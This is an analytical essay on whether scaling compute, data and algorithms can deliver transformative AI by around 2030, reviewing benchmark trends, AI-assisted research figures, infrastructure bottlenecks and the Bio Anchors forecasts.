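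A Russian news account, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives Epoch's estimate of recent progress as 14 points a year and OpenAI's, from its own version of the index, as 16.4. Each doubling of METR's 80% horizon has coincided with a gain of about five points, so 14 points a year corresponds to a doubling about every four months. But the index ranks models, and a point on it has no natural meaning because the distance between two scores depends on the statistical method. Even a clear acceleration in points therefore need not mean an equal acceleration in usefulness.

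### Why these trends are not scaling laws

METR's chart and Epoch's index relate scores to release dates, not to an input such as compute. Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, developers increased compute, but they also improved their data and algorithms, added reinforcement learning that taught models to reason, and built better scaffolding (software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts). The trend line combines the effects of all these changes. Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores came from the same model on the same day with different scaffolding, which shows how much scaffolding alone can matter.

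A rough calculation suggests that pretraining compute can't explain most of the rise in time horizons. With the corrected Chinchilla fit, halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute. If a model's error rate per step falls in proportion to its reducible loss, doubling its time horizon also takes about 49 times the compute. The 180-fold increase from GPT-4's 4 minutes to Opus 4.6's 12 hours, about 7.5 doublings, would then have needed trillions of times as much compute. No developer has increased compute by anything close to that. The assumption is crude, since errors on long tasks might well fall faster than the average loss, but a modest correction wouldn't account for such a large difference.

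Marcus similarly attributes much of the recent advance to code interpreters, verification and harnesses instead of larger models. The source of the improvement matters for extrapolation, because a power law in compute can't be used to predict the next invention comparable to reasoning models. It may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether AI will transform the economy. The record fits the weaker form of Branwen's scaling hypothesis at least as well as the strong form. In the weaker form, researchers must still find algorithms piece by piece.

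### How much AI research AI can do

OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on how much of their own research AI now does. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". The company meant a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

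A second OpenAI post under the same title, published on 18 November, gives success rates. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight. If success falls with task length at a constant rate, the agents' 50% horizon on this work was a little over two hours in October. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

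All of this is self-reported, and OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated. This could bias the trend either way, because researchers may delegate more suitable tasks as they learn what agents are good at, or harder tasks as they come to trust the agents.

Where the ideas come from matters at least as much as the success rate. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one researcher credited it with key insights. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all of their ideas for that model. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly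 half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents still struggle with research judgment and with planning experiments. Still, GPT-6.2 Astra is the first released model that OpenAI rates "High" for self-improvement, according to Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Anthropic's figures are more striking but harder to interpret. In September, the company said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

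The closest thing to an independent check is METR's 11-week examination of Anthropic's internal data. Rodriguez reports the conclusions in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.) METR's best guess was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that about 80% of the speed-up came from using AI in the research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi quotes METR as saying it had observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

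The study should somewhat reduce a sceptic's doubts, because METR saw results from unreleased models and had no product to sell. But the speed-up applies to abilities that are easy to measure, and Anthropic had METR remove most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate from the public version. METR ruled out extra computing power as the explanation, but the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up. Outsiders can't settle this disagreement without the redacted evidence.

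### Results that people other than the developers judged

Agents have done worse when experts judged the quality of their research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, but the research questions were real and the models couldn't have read the answers.

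METR's November tests support the same conclusion. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In another METR experiment, six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Volunteers in a public contest had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, with each further 1% costing an estimated $2,500 or so in human work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that each model could spend up to $10,000 per run, and that the best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, improved the time by about 1% and 1.5%. The agents were cheaper than people only up to a certain budget, which ranged from $0 to $3,300 depending on the model. The contest's maintainer thought he could use about 70% of the ideas, though many weren't very original. Newer models may do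 better, and the estimate of the human cost is very uncertain.

The best models still have trouble even with ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's Capabilities Index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from company data that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and about 9 minutes inside Google. Estimates based on Epoch's index and METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer. Part of the difference arises because METR's human times are for generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Allowing for a tenfold difference leaves a gap of three or four times, which the untidiness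 of real work could easily explain. Naam's stronger point is that the length of task AI could complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmarks would predict, though five months is a short period and the mix of tasks may have changed.

Even when agents finish the work, people outside the company may not benefit. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI tools raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise correspondingly. Writing code is only part of producing software that people want, and transformative AI would have to speed up the other parts too, or make them unnecessary.

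### Whether an essential ability is missing

A deeper objection is that language models lack something transformative AI needs, and that more scale won't supply it. LeCun has long argued that an intelligent system needs a model of the physical world, learned largely from the senses, that it can use to plan. In September 2026 he still maintained that language models were not a viable route to human-level intelligence. The best reply is that transformative AI doesn't have to be human-level in every respect. Karnofsky allowed for systems that accelerate science while lacking many human abilities. The limits LeCun describes could hold back robotics but not AI research, though much of science also needs laboratory work.

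Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a different explanation in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel: models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared them to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours. Another student who did well after only 100 hours would probably have the better career. Reinforcement learning on tasks that resemble the tests gives models the first kind of skill, which would explain why their economic effects lag so far behind their benchmark scores. If he is right, we should expect a gap like the one between Epoch's index and its office tasks. Defenders of scaling can cite a model's score of 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, whose puzzles are meant to be new to the models. But reaching that score took several generations of development, so it doesn't show that the model can learn a new kind of work as quickly as a person.

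The most detailed version of the objection comes from *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 debate between the AI safety researchers Abram Demski and Tsvi. Demski put the probability of AGI by 2030 at about 60%. Tsvi put the probability that the AI companies' current research would produce it by then at less than 4%.

Tsvi mainly argues that general intelligence probably depends on several algorithmic ideas that people have not yet found. Evolution found them through an enormous search, and he sees no strong evidence that today's networks contain them. He distinguishes working out an idea for oneself from copying it. Children mostly form the concept of a chair on their own and attach the word later, whereas language models mostly learn concepts from what people have written. It is also hard for models to learn from text how to make discoveries, because mathematicians publish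 the finished proof and leave out the false starts and half-formed hunches that led to it.

He adds that people who see a model do something impressive tend to conclude that it is more intelligent than they thought, but they should also conclude that the task needed less general intelligence than they had assumed. A high score is weaker evidence of general intelligence once we know that a system can achieve it in some narrower way.

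Demski conceded that the models of 2025 were bad at novel work and needed far more data than people do, but he doubted that these limits were permanent. In the BabyLM challenge, researchers had trained language models to about GPT-2's level on roughly as much text as a person encounters. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers doesn't need human records of discovery, because the model generates its own attempts and learns from those that work. AI companies had already changed their methods twice when the old ones were no longer enough, first adding human feedback and then training in reasoning.

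Tsvi replied that GPT-2's level was much lower than a person's. This is a strong answer, since a child learns far more from the same amount of language. But Demski also argued that models could help without becoming creative. If they automated the laborious parts of research, people would have more time to find the missing ideas. Tsvi thought this was unlikely to more than double the speed of the research that matters. METR's estimate for Anthropic is about double, but it measures progress on the companies' current path, which Tsvi thought was largely irrelevant.

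AI's mathematical ability has changed most since the debate. Demski had complained that when he asked models to prove a new theorem, they gave a plausible proof with an elementary logical error. Given the FrontierMath results, that no longer describes the best systems well. The change is much larger if later reports are right. Zvi writes in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. This is a commentator's account, and his earlier post called it a claimed proof. If the account holds up, it would be unreasonable to claim that AI systems only recombine textbook material, though it would still matter how many of the main ideas were Alpoge's.

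Recent language models can therefore carry out long chains of steps, cope with unfamiliar puzzles and do new mathematics, contrary to earlier claims. The claim that models learn much less than people do from each example still stands. Models also haven't shown good judgment about which questions are worth asking, and the rejected research papers and useless evaluations suggest that they lack it. Their judgment can be poor even in simple matters. Zvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted.

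Both remaining weaknesses appear where feedback is slow or scarce, which is also where reinforcement learning is hardest to apply. A defender of short timelines can reply that people could go on supplying the judgment, but their share of the work would then limit the speed. If AI does a fraction f of research instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, research becomes at most 1/(1 − f) times as fast. Doubling the speed requires AI to do at least half of the work. Cotra's example of a tenfold speed-up requires at least 90%, which leaves very little room for human judgment about what to try next.

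## Whether the inputs can keep growing for a few years

Step 5 claims that the inputs to training can grow by the necessary amount within a few years. It is the only step of the argument with a timeframe. Nobody knows what the necessary amount is, because step 4 doesn't specify the loss at which transformative abilities would appear. But forecasters can estimate how far compute, money, power and data could grow by about 2030, and the scaling laws give some idea of how much that growth would reduce the loss.

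### How fast the inputs are growing

Developers have increased the compute they use to train leading language models about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026. Training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 each dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more computing power every year. Together, these rates imply that compute grows about 5.2-fold a year, with higher spending accounting for about three quarters of the growth on a logarithmic scale and better chips for the rest.

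Single sites and companies are growing a little more slowly. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. Epoch AI found that the record for one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts (GW) of data-centre capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

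The fivefold trend is least certain for the newest models. Neither Epoch AI nor the developers appear to have published a training-compute figure for any closed leading model of 2026. In July, Epoch still listed Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The best clue about OpenAI comes from its president, Greg Brockman, who said that GPT-6 Astra was its first run on more than 100,000 chips (PC Gamer, *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, 2026). 100,000 H100s running as long and as efficiently as the 16,000 that trained Meta's Llama 3.1 would have used 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Astra's chips are newer and faster, and OpenAI hasn't said how long they ran, so the true figure could be several times higher. Vladimir Nesov, in a forum post called *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, guesses 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for the largest pretraining runs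 of 2026.

### Four possible bottlenecks

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. That is about 10,000 times GPT-4's compute and 400 times Grok 4's. Starting from Grok 4, developers would reach that scale in a little over four years if compute grew fourfold a year, and in under four years if it grew fivefold. The table gives the largest run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030.

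| Constraint | Largest run by 2030, FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power, at a single campus | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power, across many linked sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip manufacturing | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI expected power to run short first. A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would take 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 3.1's, which needed 27 megawatts. By 2030, chips might be four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic might double their efficiency again, and runs might last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1's, or 6 GW. Epoch guessed that the best-supplied American company would have a third of some 30 GW of AI capacity in 2030, and could put 80% of its share, or about 8 GW,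 into one run.

Companies now plan to move faster than that. OpenAI internally forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). This is roughly what the 2024 analysis estimated the leading company could have in 2030, though much of OpenAI's capacity will serve customers. Some sites are also being built faster than expected. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued that larger sites take longer to build, and expected Meta's Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030. A more recent projection has Hyperion reaching the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028.

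At Llama 3.1's efficiency, a site that size could do about 3.5 × 10^28 FLOP in nine months, or twice that with 8-bit arithmetic. Jaeho Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected a Microsoft site to manage over 225 runs of GPT-4's size each month by the end of 2027, a similar total over nine months. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 requires a training run of about 6 × 10^28 FLOP by mid-2028. One site could therefore come close to the trend until then if its owner used all of it for a single training run.

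The 2024 analysis estimated that chip supply would allow one training run to use 100 million H100 equivalents, with a range from 20 million to 400 million. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million in total by the end of 2025, two thirds of them that year. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will pass 100 million in 2027 and reach about 870 million by the end of 2029, so the run would need about 12% of that total. But sales growth has already fallen from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

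Latency is the last constraint that growing training runs would reach. Each training step passes through the network's layers in order, forwards and then backwards, and larger models need more of these sequential operations. Developers can process more text in parallel at each step, but beyond a certain batch size the extra text helps less and less. This limits how much useful training a company can do in a fixed number of months, however many chips it owns. The limit is at least 15 times the size of the run that Epoch thought feasible by 2030.

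### When the leading developers run out of room

OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute has grown faster than chip production because they have taken a larger share of the world's AI compute. They probably used 15% to 20% of it at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies start with a fifth of the total and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's stock.

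To keep quadrupling from there, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, even with better chips. Annual spending on AI data centres and chips is already approaching $1 trillion, or about 3% of American output. By mid-2026, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch thinks such growth from $1 trillion would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically. So after about 2028, step 5 starts to depend on the conclusion it is meant to support.

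Longer training runs will also stop adding to the growth in compute. Since 2020, developers have made their runs about 1.4 times as long each year, but there are economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months. Epoch AI expects leading runs to reach that length around 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029. If developers don't buy extra chips to compensate, growth in training compute would fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6 times, and compute would grow 46 times over three years instead of 125 times. Developers who want more chips have to order early, because a gigawatt site takes about two years to build. Most gigawatt sites that will be running at the end of 2028 are probably already under way.

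Even so, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* considers it feasible for existing trends in investment, data, hardware, energy and compute to continue until 2030. It lists a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or power among the most credible reasons for a slowdown. Physical limits look less pressing than they did in 2024, but financing looks like a bigger constraint because investors would have to put up several times today's record sums before seeing most of the returns.

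### Whether the text will run out

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) compares the growth of training datasets with the stock of public text written by people. If current trends continue, the researchers expect developers to train on datasets as large as the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if they train smaller models on more text than would make the best use of their training compute.

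Dwarkesh Patel's 2023 essay *Will Scaling Work?* gives the most pessimistic version of the problem, in the voice of a sceptic. The sceptic assumes that training an AI reliable enough to write a scientific paper would take 10^35 FLOP, and concludes that developers have 100,000 times less data than they need. The arithmetic is sound, since at 20 tokens per parameter a run of that size needs nearly 600 quadrillion tokens. But that run is 500,000 times larger than the 2 × 10^29 FLOP run that Epoch thinks feasible by 2030, and the mathematical results of 2026 suggest that 10^35 was far too high a requirement, at least for papers in mathematics. By the same rule, the run Epoch thinks feasible needs about 800 trillion tokens, and Epoch estimates the supply in 2030 at 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion.

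That supply includes more than new text. The indexed web holds about 500 trillion words and may grow by half by 2030. Images, audio and video could plausibly triple the total, and developers can train on the same material several times. Villalobos and colleagues also suggest using model-generated text and methods that learn more from each example. Generated text is most promising where an external check, such as a proof checker or a program's tests, can reject mistakes. Without such a check, a model trained on its own output gains little new information.

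Nesov is less optimistic. He guesses that the largest pretraining runs in 2028 will have 4.5 times less fresh text than would be ideal, and those in 2031 will have 15 times less. He suggests compensating partly by repeating the text and partly by training a larger model. A developer short by a factor of 15 would make four passes over the text and train a model four times larger than usual. He estimates a larger shortage partly because he assumes sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. By his estimates, these models do best when trained on far more than 20 tokens for each parameter in use.

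### What 125 times the compute would buy

Fivefold annual growth for three years would multiply compute by 125, from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP to about 6 × 10^28. With the best split between model size and data, the corrected Chinchilla fit gives a reducible loss of 0.047 nats at the start and 0.020 at the end. That is a 58% drop, but total loss falls by only 1.5%, from 1.864 nats to 1.837.

The formula also shows how much a shortage of text would matter. At the starting level of compute, the best split is 2.3 trillion parameters and 36 trillion tokens. The table compares three ways to use 125 times as much compute, counting up to four passes over a text as equal to fresh text.

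| Supply of text | Parameters | Tokens processed | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much fresh text as the best split requires | 28 trillion | 380 trillion | 0.020 |
| Four passes over the original 36 trillion tokens | 73 trillion | 144 trillion | 0.021 |
| One pass over the original 36 trillion tokens | 290 trillion | 36 trillion | 0.027 |

By this calculation, developers could go three years without any new text and lose almost nothing in accuracy by repeating the text they have. The resulting model would cost about 2.6 times as much to run, because it would have 73 trillion parameters instead of 28 trillion. The result depends on the formula holding at 20 million times the largest of Hoffmann and colleagues' nine compute budgets. The evidence on repetition comes from models with at most 9 billion parameters, and larger models may memorise repeated text sooner. Even so, the calculation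 suggests that a shortage of text alone is unlikely to stop the loss from falling before 2030.

It is harder to judge whether this fall in loss would matter. The fall is 0.027 nats, about the gap the formula gives between Gopher and Chinchilla, which scored nearly eight points apart on MMLU. A similar gain would be useful, but a fall of this size is no reason to expect AI to transform the economy. If 125 times the compute is to be enough for transformative AI, the extra ability will probably have to come from post-training, better algorithms, or a threshold in ability that happens to lie within this narrow range of loss.

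### Reinforcement learning and inference

Developers have already stopped putting all their extra compute into pretraining. Earlier GPT models each used roughly a hundred times as much training compute as the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern. OpenAI instead trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, a large pretrained model that disappointed many people. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* predicted that OpenAI would return to larger runs once it had learned to scale post-training productively.

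The Chinchilla formula doesn't cover post-training, and the best-known attempt to find a scaling law for its reinforcement learning gives a curve of a different shape. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted the share of problems that a model solves, R, as

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting score, A is the score's ceiling, C_mid is the compute that gives half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the rise is. If B is 1, ten times C_mid gives 91% of the possible gain, and a hundred times C_mid gives 99%. If the model and training problems stay fixed, extra compute soon adds very little to the score.

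Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. In their longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours closely predicted the next 50,000. More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the performance ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and a larger model also had a higher ceiling. The ceiling therefore depends on the model and training recipe, and is not a general limit of reinforcement learning. It may also reflect a shortage of problems, because longer training meant more passes over the same set of about 53,000.

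*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that most runs end long before any plateau would appear, and that a straight line in the logarithm of compute fits the data as well as a curve that levels off. In mathematics, both made reliable predictions up to about twice the compute used in the fit, but they did less well on coding and planning. By comparison, OpenAI extrapolated over a factor of 10,000 in compute to forecast GPT-4's loss. Predictions that are reliable for only one doubling are far too weak to support a forecast for 2030.

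Scaling up reinforcement learning now also requires larger increases in total compute. DeepSeek used only 3.75% as much compute for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning as for its pretraining. Starting from that ratio, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises total compute by a third, a second tenfold increase multiplies it by about 3.5, and the next multiplies it by about 8. The philosopher Toby Ord has similarly argued that the rapid gains from reasoning models were partly a one-off, because developers started with so little reinforcement learning. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4, so developers have probably already made the increases that add little to total compute.

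The benchmarks don't show this slowdown yet. Epoch AI's index of capabilities has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. If Ord is right, progress should slow as developers face the higher costs. It hasn't slowed in two years, which is moderate evidence against him. But OpenAI's spending on compute roughly tripled every year and Anthropic's quadrupled, which could have hidden falling returns.

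Companies can also let a finished model work longer on each problem. This needs no new training run, but it takes extra compute every time the model is used. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in the year to November 2026, while compute grew 2.6 times, according to Epoch AI. Demand for tokens still seemed to be growing much faster than supply. Companies use the same chips to serve customers and to do research. OpenAI divided its compute about equally between the two in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024.

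### Better algorithms

Better algorithms let developers reach the same loss with less compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho and colleagues, estimated from about 230 published models that efficiency had improved around 20,000-fold in nine years, or threefold a year. Other estimates are about sixfold a year and 16- to 60-fold a year. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. For example, an estimate based on how little compute a later developer needs to match an older model's test scores also counts what the developer learned by copying better models, which doesn't help the developers of the most capable models.

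If efficiency triples every year, fivefold annual growth in compute becomes fifteenfold growth in "effective" compute. Over three years, effective compute then grows by a factor of 3,375, and the reducible loss in the example falls to 0.011 nats instead of 0.020. Forecasters often multiply the two rates this way, but doing so assumes that algorithms would improve at the same rate regardless of what happened to compute.

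Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give good reasons to doubt that. They removed well-known improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The individual gains, including the gain from replacing the older LSTM design with transformers, multiply to 21.7-fold, but the improvements together gave only a 7.9-fold gain.

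Gundlach and colleagues then compared LSTMs and transformers at several sizes. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. When they extended the two curves to the scale of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold efficiency gain over an LSTM. The move to transformers and the Chinchilla rule made up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale, and both help more at larger scales. The largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so this is a very long extrapolation. But if it is roughly right, much of what looked like a steady stream of inventions was a few inventions that helped more as compute grew, and slower growth in compute would slow algorithmic progress too.

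### What a slowdown would do to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what this could mean for the length of task that AI can complete. They let the time horizon depend on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and assumed that efficiency improves according to how much compute researchers spend on experiments. Between 2019 and 2025, horizons and compute both grew at steady exponential rates. In the model, this is possible only if

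growth rate of the time horizon = c × growth rate of research and training compute

where c is a constant. Halving the growth of compute then halves the growth of the horizon.

As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms stay the same. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, with a similar slope in both families and some levelling off at the top. Using OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which growth slows from about 2028, they estimate that the first AI able to do month-long tasks with 50% success will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% success, the delay is seven years. Longer tasks and higher reliability are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the years of slower growth.

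Recent data fit the model poorly. In the model, horizon growth can speed up only if compute growth does. But the doubling time for horizons has shortened from about seven months to about four, while training compute has kept to its fivefold trend and OpenAI's total compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. Reinforcement learning or better scaffolding probably caused the speedup, and a forecaster who allows for one such surprise should allow for others. The model also assumes that compute, rather than research labour, limits algorithmic progress. If AI systems can do enough of the research themselves, and good ideas can substitute for large experiments, progress could continue after compute growth slows. Whitfill and colleagues say that their assumption rules this out.

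A slowdown around 2028 would also change how a forecaster should spread her probability over the years. Nesov guesses that the largest pretraining run will grow 15-fold from 2026 to 2028, then 11-fold from 2028 to 2031. Suppose she thinks that some unknown amount of compute in that range would be enough for transformative AI, and that each tenfold step is equally likely to contain it. She should then give each year before 2028 about 1.7 times the probability of each year after it. If the threshold is above that range, the wait could be long, because each further tenfold increase would take about three years instead of less than two.

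## Forecasts built on scaling, and how they have fared

Step 4 requires knowing the level of loss at which transformative abilities appear, which nobody has measured. To get a date, forecasters have had to substitute something they can estimate. Some use the computing power of the brain, some use the length of text that would fool an expert, and most of the recent ones extend trends in what models can do.

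### Biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, usually called Bio Anchors, took the brain as its yardstick and didn't use the training loss at all. She supposed that a transformative model would do roughly as much computation per second as a human brain, with a wide margin for error, and then asked how much compute it would take to train a network that large. In the main versions of the estimate,

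training compute = F × H × D

F is the number of operations the model performs per second of its own experience, and D is the number of examples it needs. H, the effective horizon length, is the number of seconds the model must act before it gets useful feedback on its performance. H is about a second for next-token prediction but could be weeks for learning to run a research project.

Suppose F is 10^16, about ten times a common estimate for the brain, and D is 22 trillion, which a commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* gives as the report's median. A horizon of one second then requires 2 × 10^29 FLOP, a horizon of 1,000 seconds 2 × 10^32, and a horizon of one day 2 × 10^34. Cotra combined six anchors in a weighted average. Three used short, medium and long horizons, and the other three were based on the computation a brain performs while a child grows up, the size of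 the human genome, and all the computation that nervous systems performed during evolution. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) complain in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* that the result spans more than 20 orders of magnitude.

Scaling laws enter only through D. Cotra relied largely on the 2020 laws and assumed that the number of training examples grows as N^0.8. Under the Chinchilla rule, that number grows in proportion to N, so a model of a given size needed more data and the estimated date moved later. Several readers found this perverse, because the Chinchilla result reduced the compute needed to reach any given loss. The date moved later because Bio Anchors bases model size on the brain and holds it fixed. A forecaster who fixed the loss instead would have moved the date earlier.

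Cotra turned a compute requirement into a date by projecting computing prices, developers' spending and algorithmic progress, and got a median of about 2050. Her 2022 revision, *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved it to about 2040, mainly because she had lowered her threshold for transformative AI. Her new figures implied that the chance of it arriving was nearly 4% a year from 2036 to 2040 but only 1% a year in the 2040s. When readers objected to so steep a drop, she replied that the growth in spending couldn't last if it hadn't produced transformative AI by then.

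Karnofsky defended the method in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, though he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard. He valued it for ruling out extreme dates rather than for picking one.

### What Bio Anchors got wrong

Cotra's median of 2050 now looks late to most people who work on this question. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes the error mainly to her estimate of algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, whereas Epoch AI later estimated 200%. She came close on spending and the price of computing. She expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but by Epoch's figures it grew 10.7-fold. Over six years, that difference compounds to a factor of nearly 700.

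Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a famous network from 2012, halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model, partly because researchers can't directly optimise for a task that no system can yet do. But according to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy, so her adjustment went in the wrong direction.

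Simple division shows how much the growth rate matters. Astral Codex Ten puts the distance from GPT-3 to the requirement at about twelve orders of magnitude. At 3.6-fold growth a year, crossing it takes about 22 years, and at 10.7-fold it takes about 12, which would mean around 2032. (Cotra's own date was later than the first figure because she expected spending to slow down.)

Tom Davidson extended Bio Anchors in 2023 with a model of how automating AI research would speed up further progress, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. The AI Futures Project explains in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) that such models divide research into many tasks, estimate how much more effective compute AI needs to go from automating 20% of them to all of them, and feed the extra research back into software efficiency. *Takeoff speeds update* put newer growth rates into Davidson's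 model and projected full automation of the economy around 2030, or 2035 in a conservative scenario. It gives the old and new growth rates as about 2.5-fold and 12-fold a year, a somewhat larger gap than Astral Codex Ten reports.

The corrected date hasn't arrived, so nobody has tested it. Astral Codex Ten leans towards the view that the method was sound and only one number was wrong, and it is impressive that such an early model included the right inputs. But the corrected date's agreement with other current forecasts is weak support, because those forecasters have seen the same growth figures. The past six years tested Cotra's projections of compute supply, but hardly tested her estimate of how much compute is enough, except by making the lowest requirements look wrong. The corrected date also assumes that the fast rate will last into the 2030s, even though growth in compute is likely to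 slow from about 2028.

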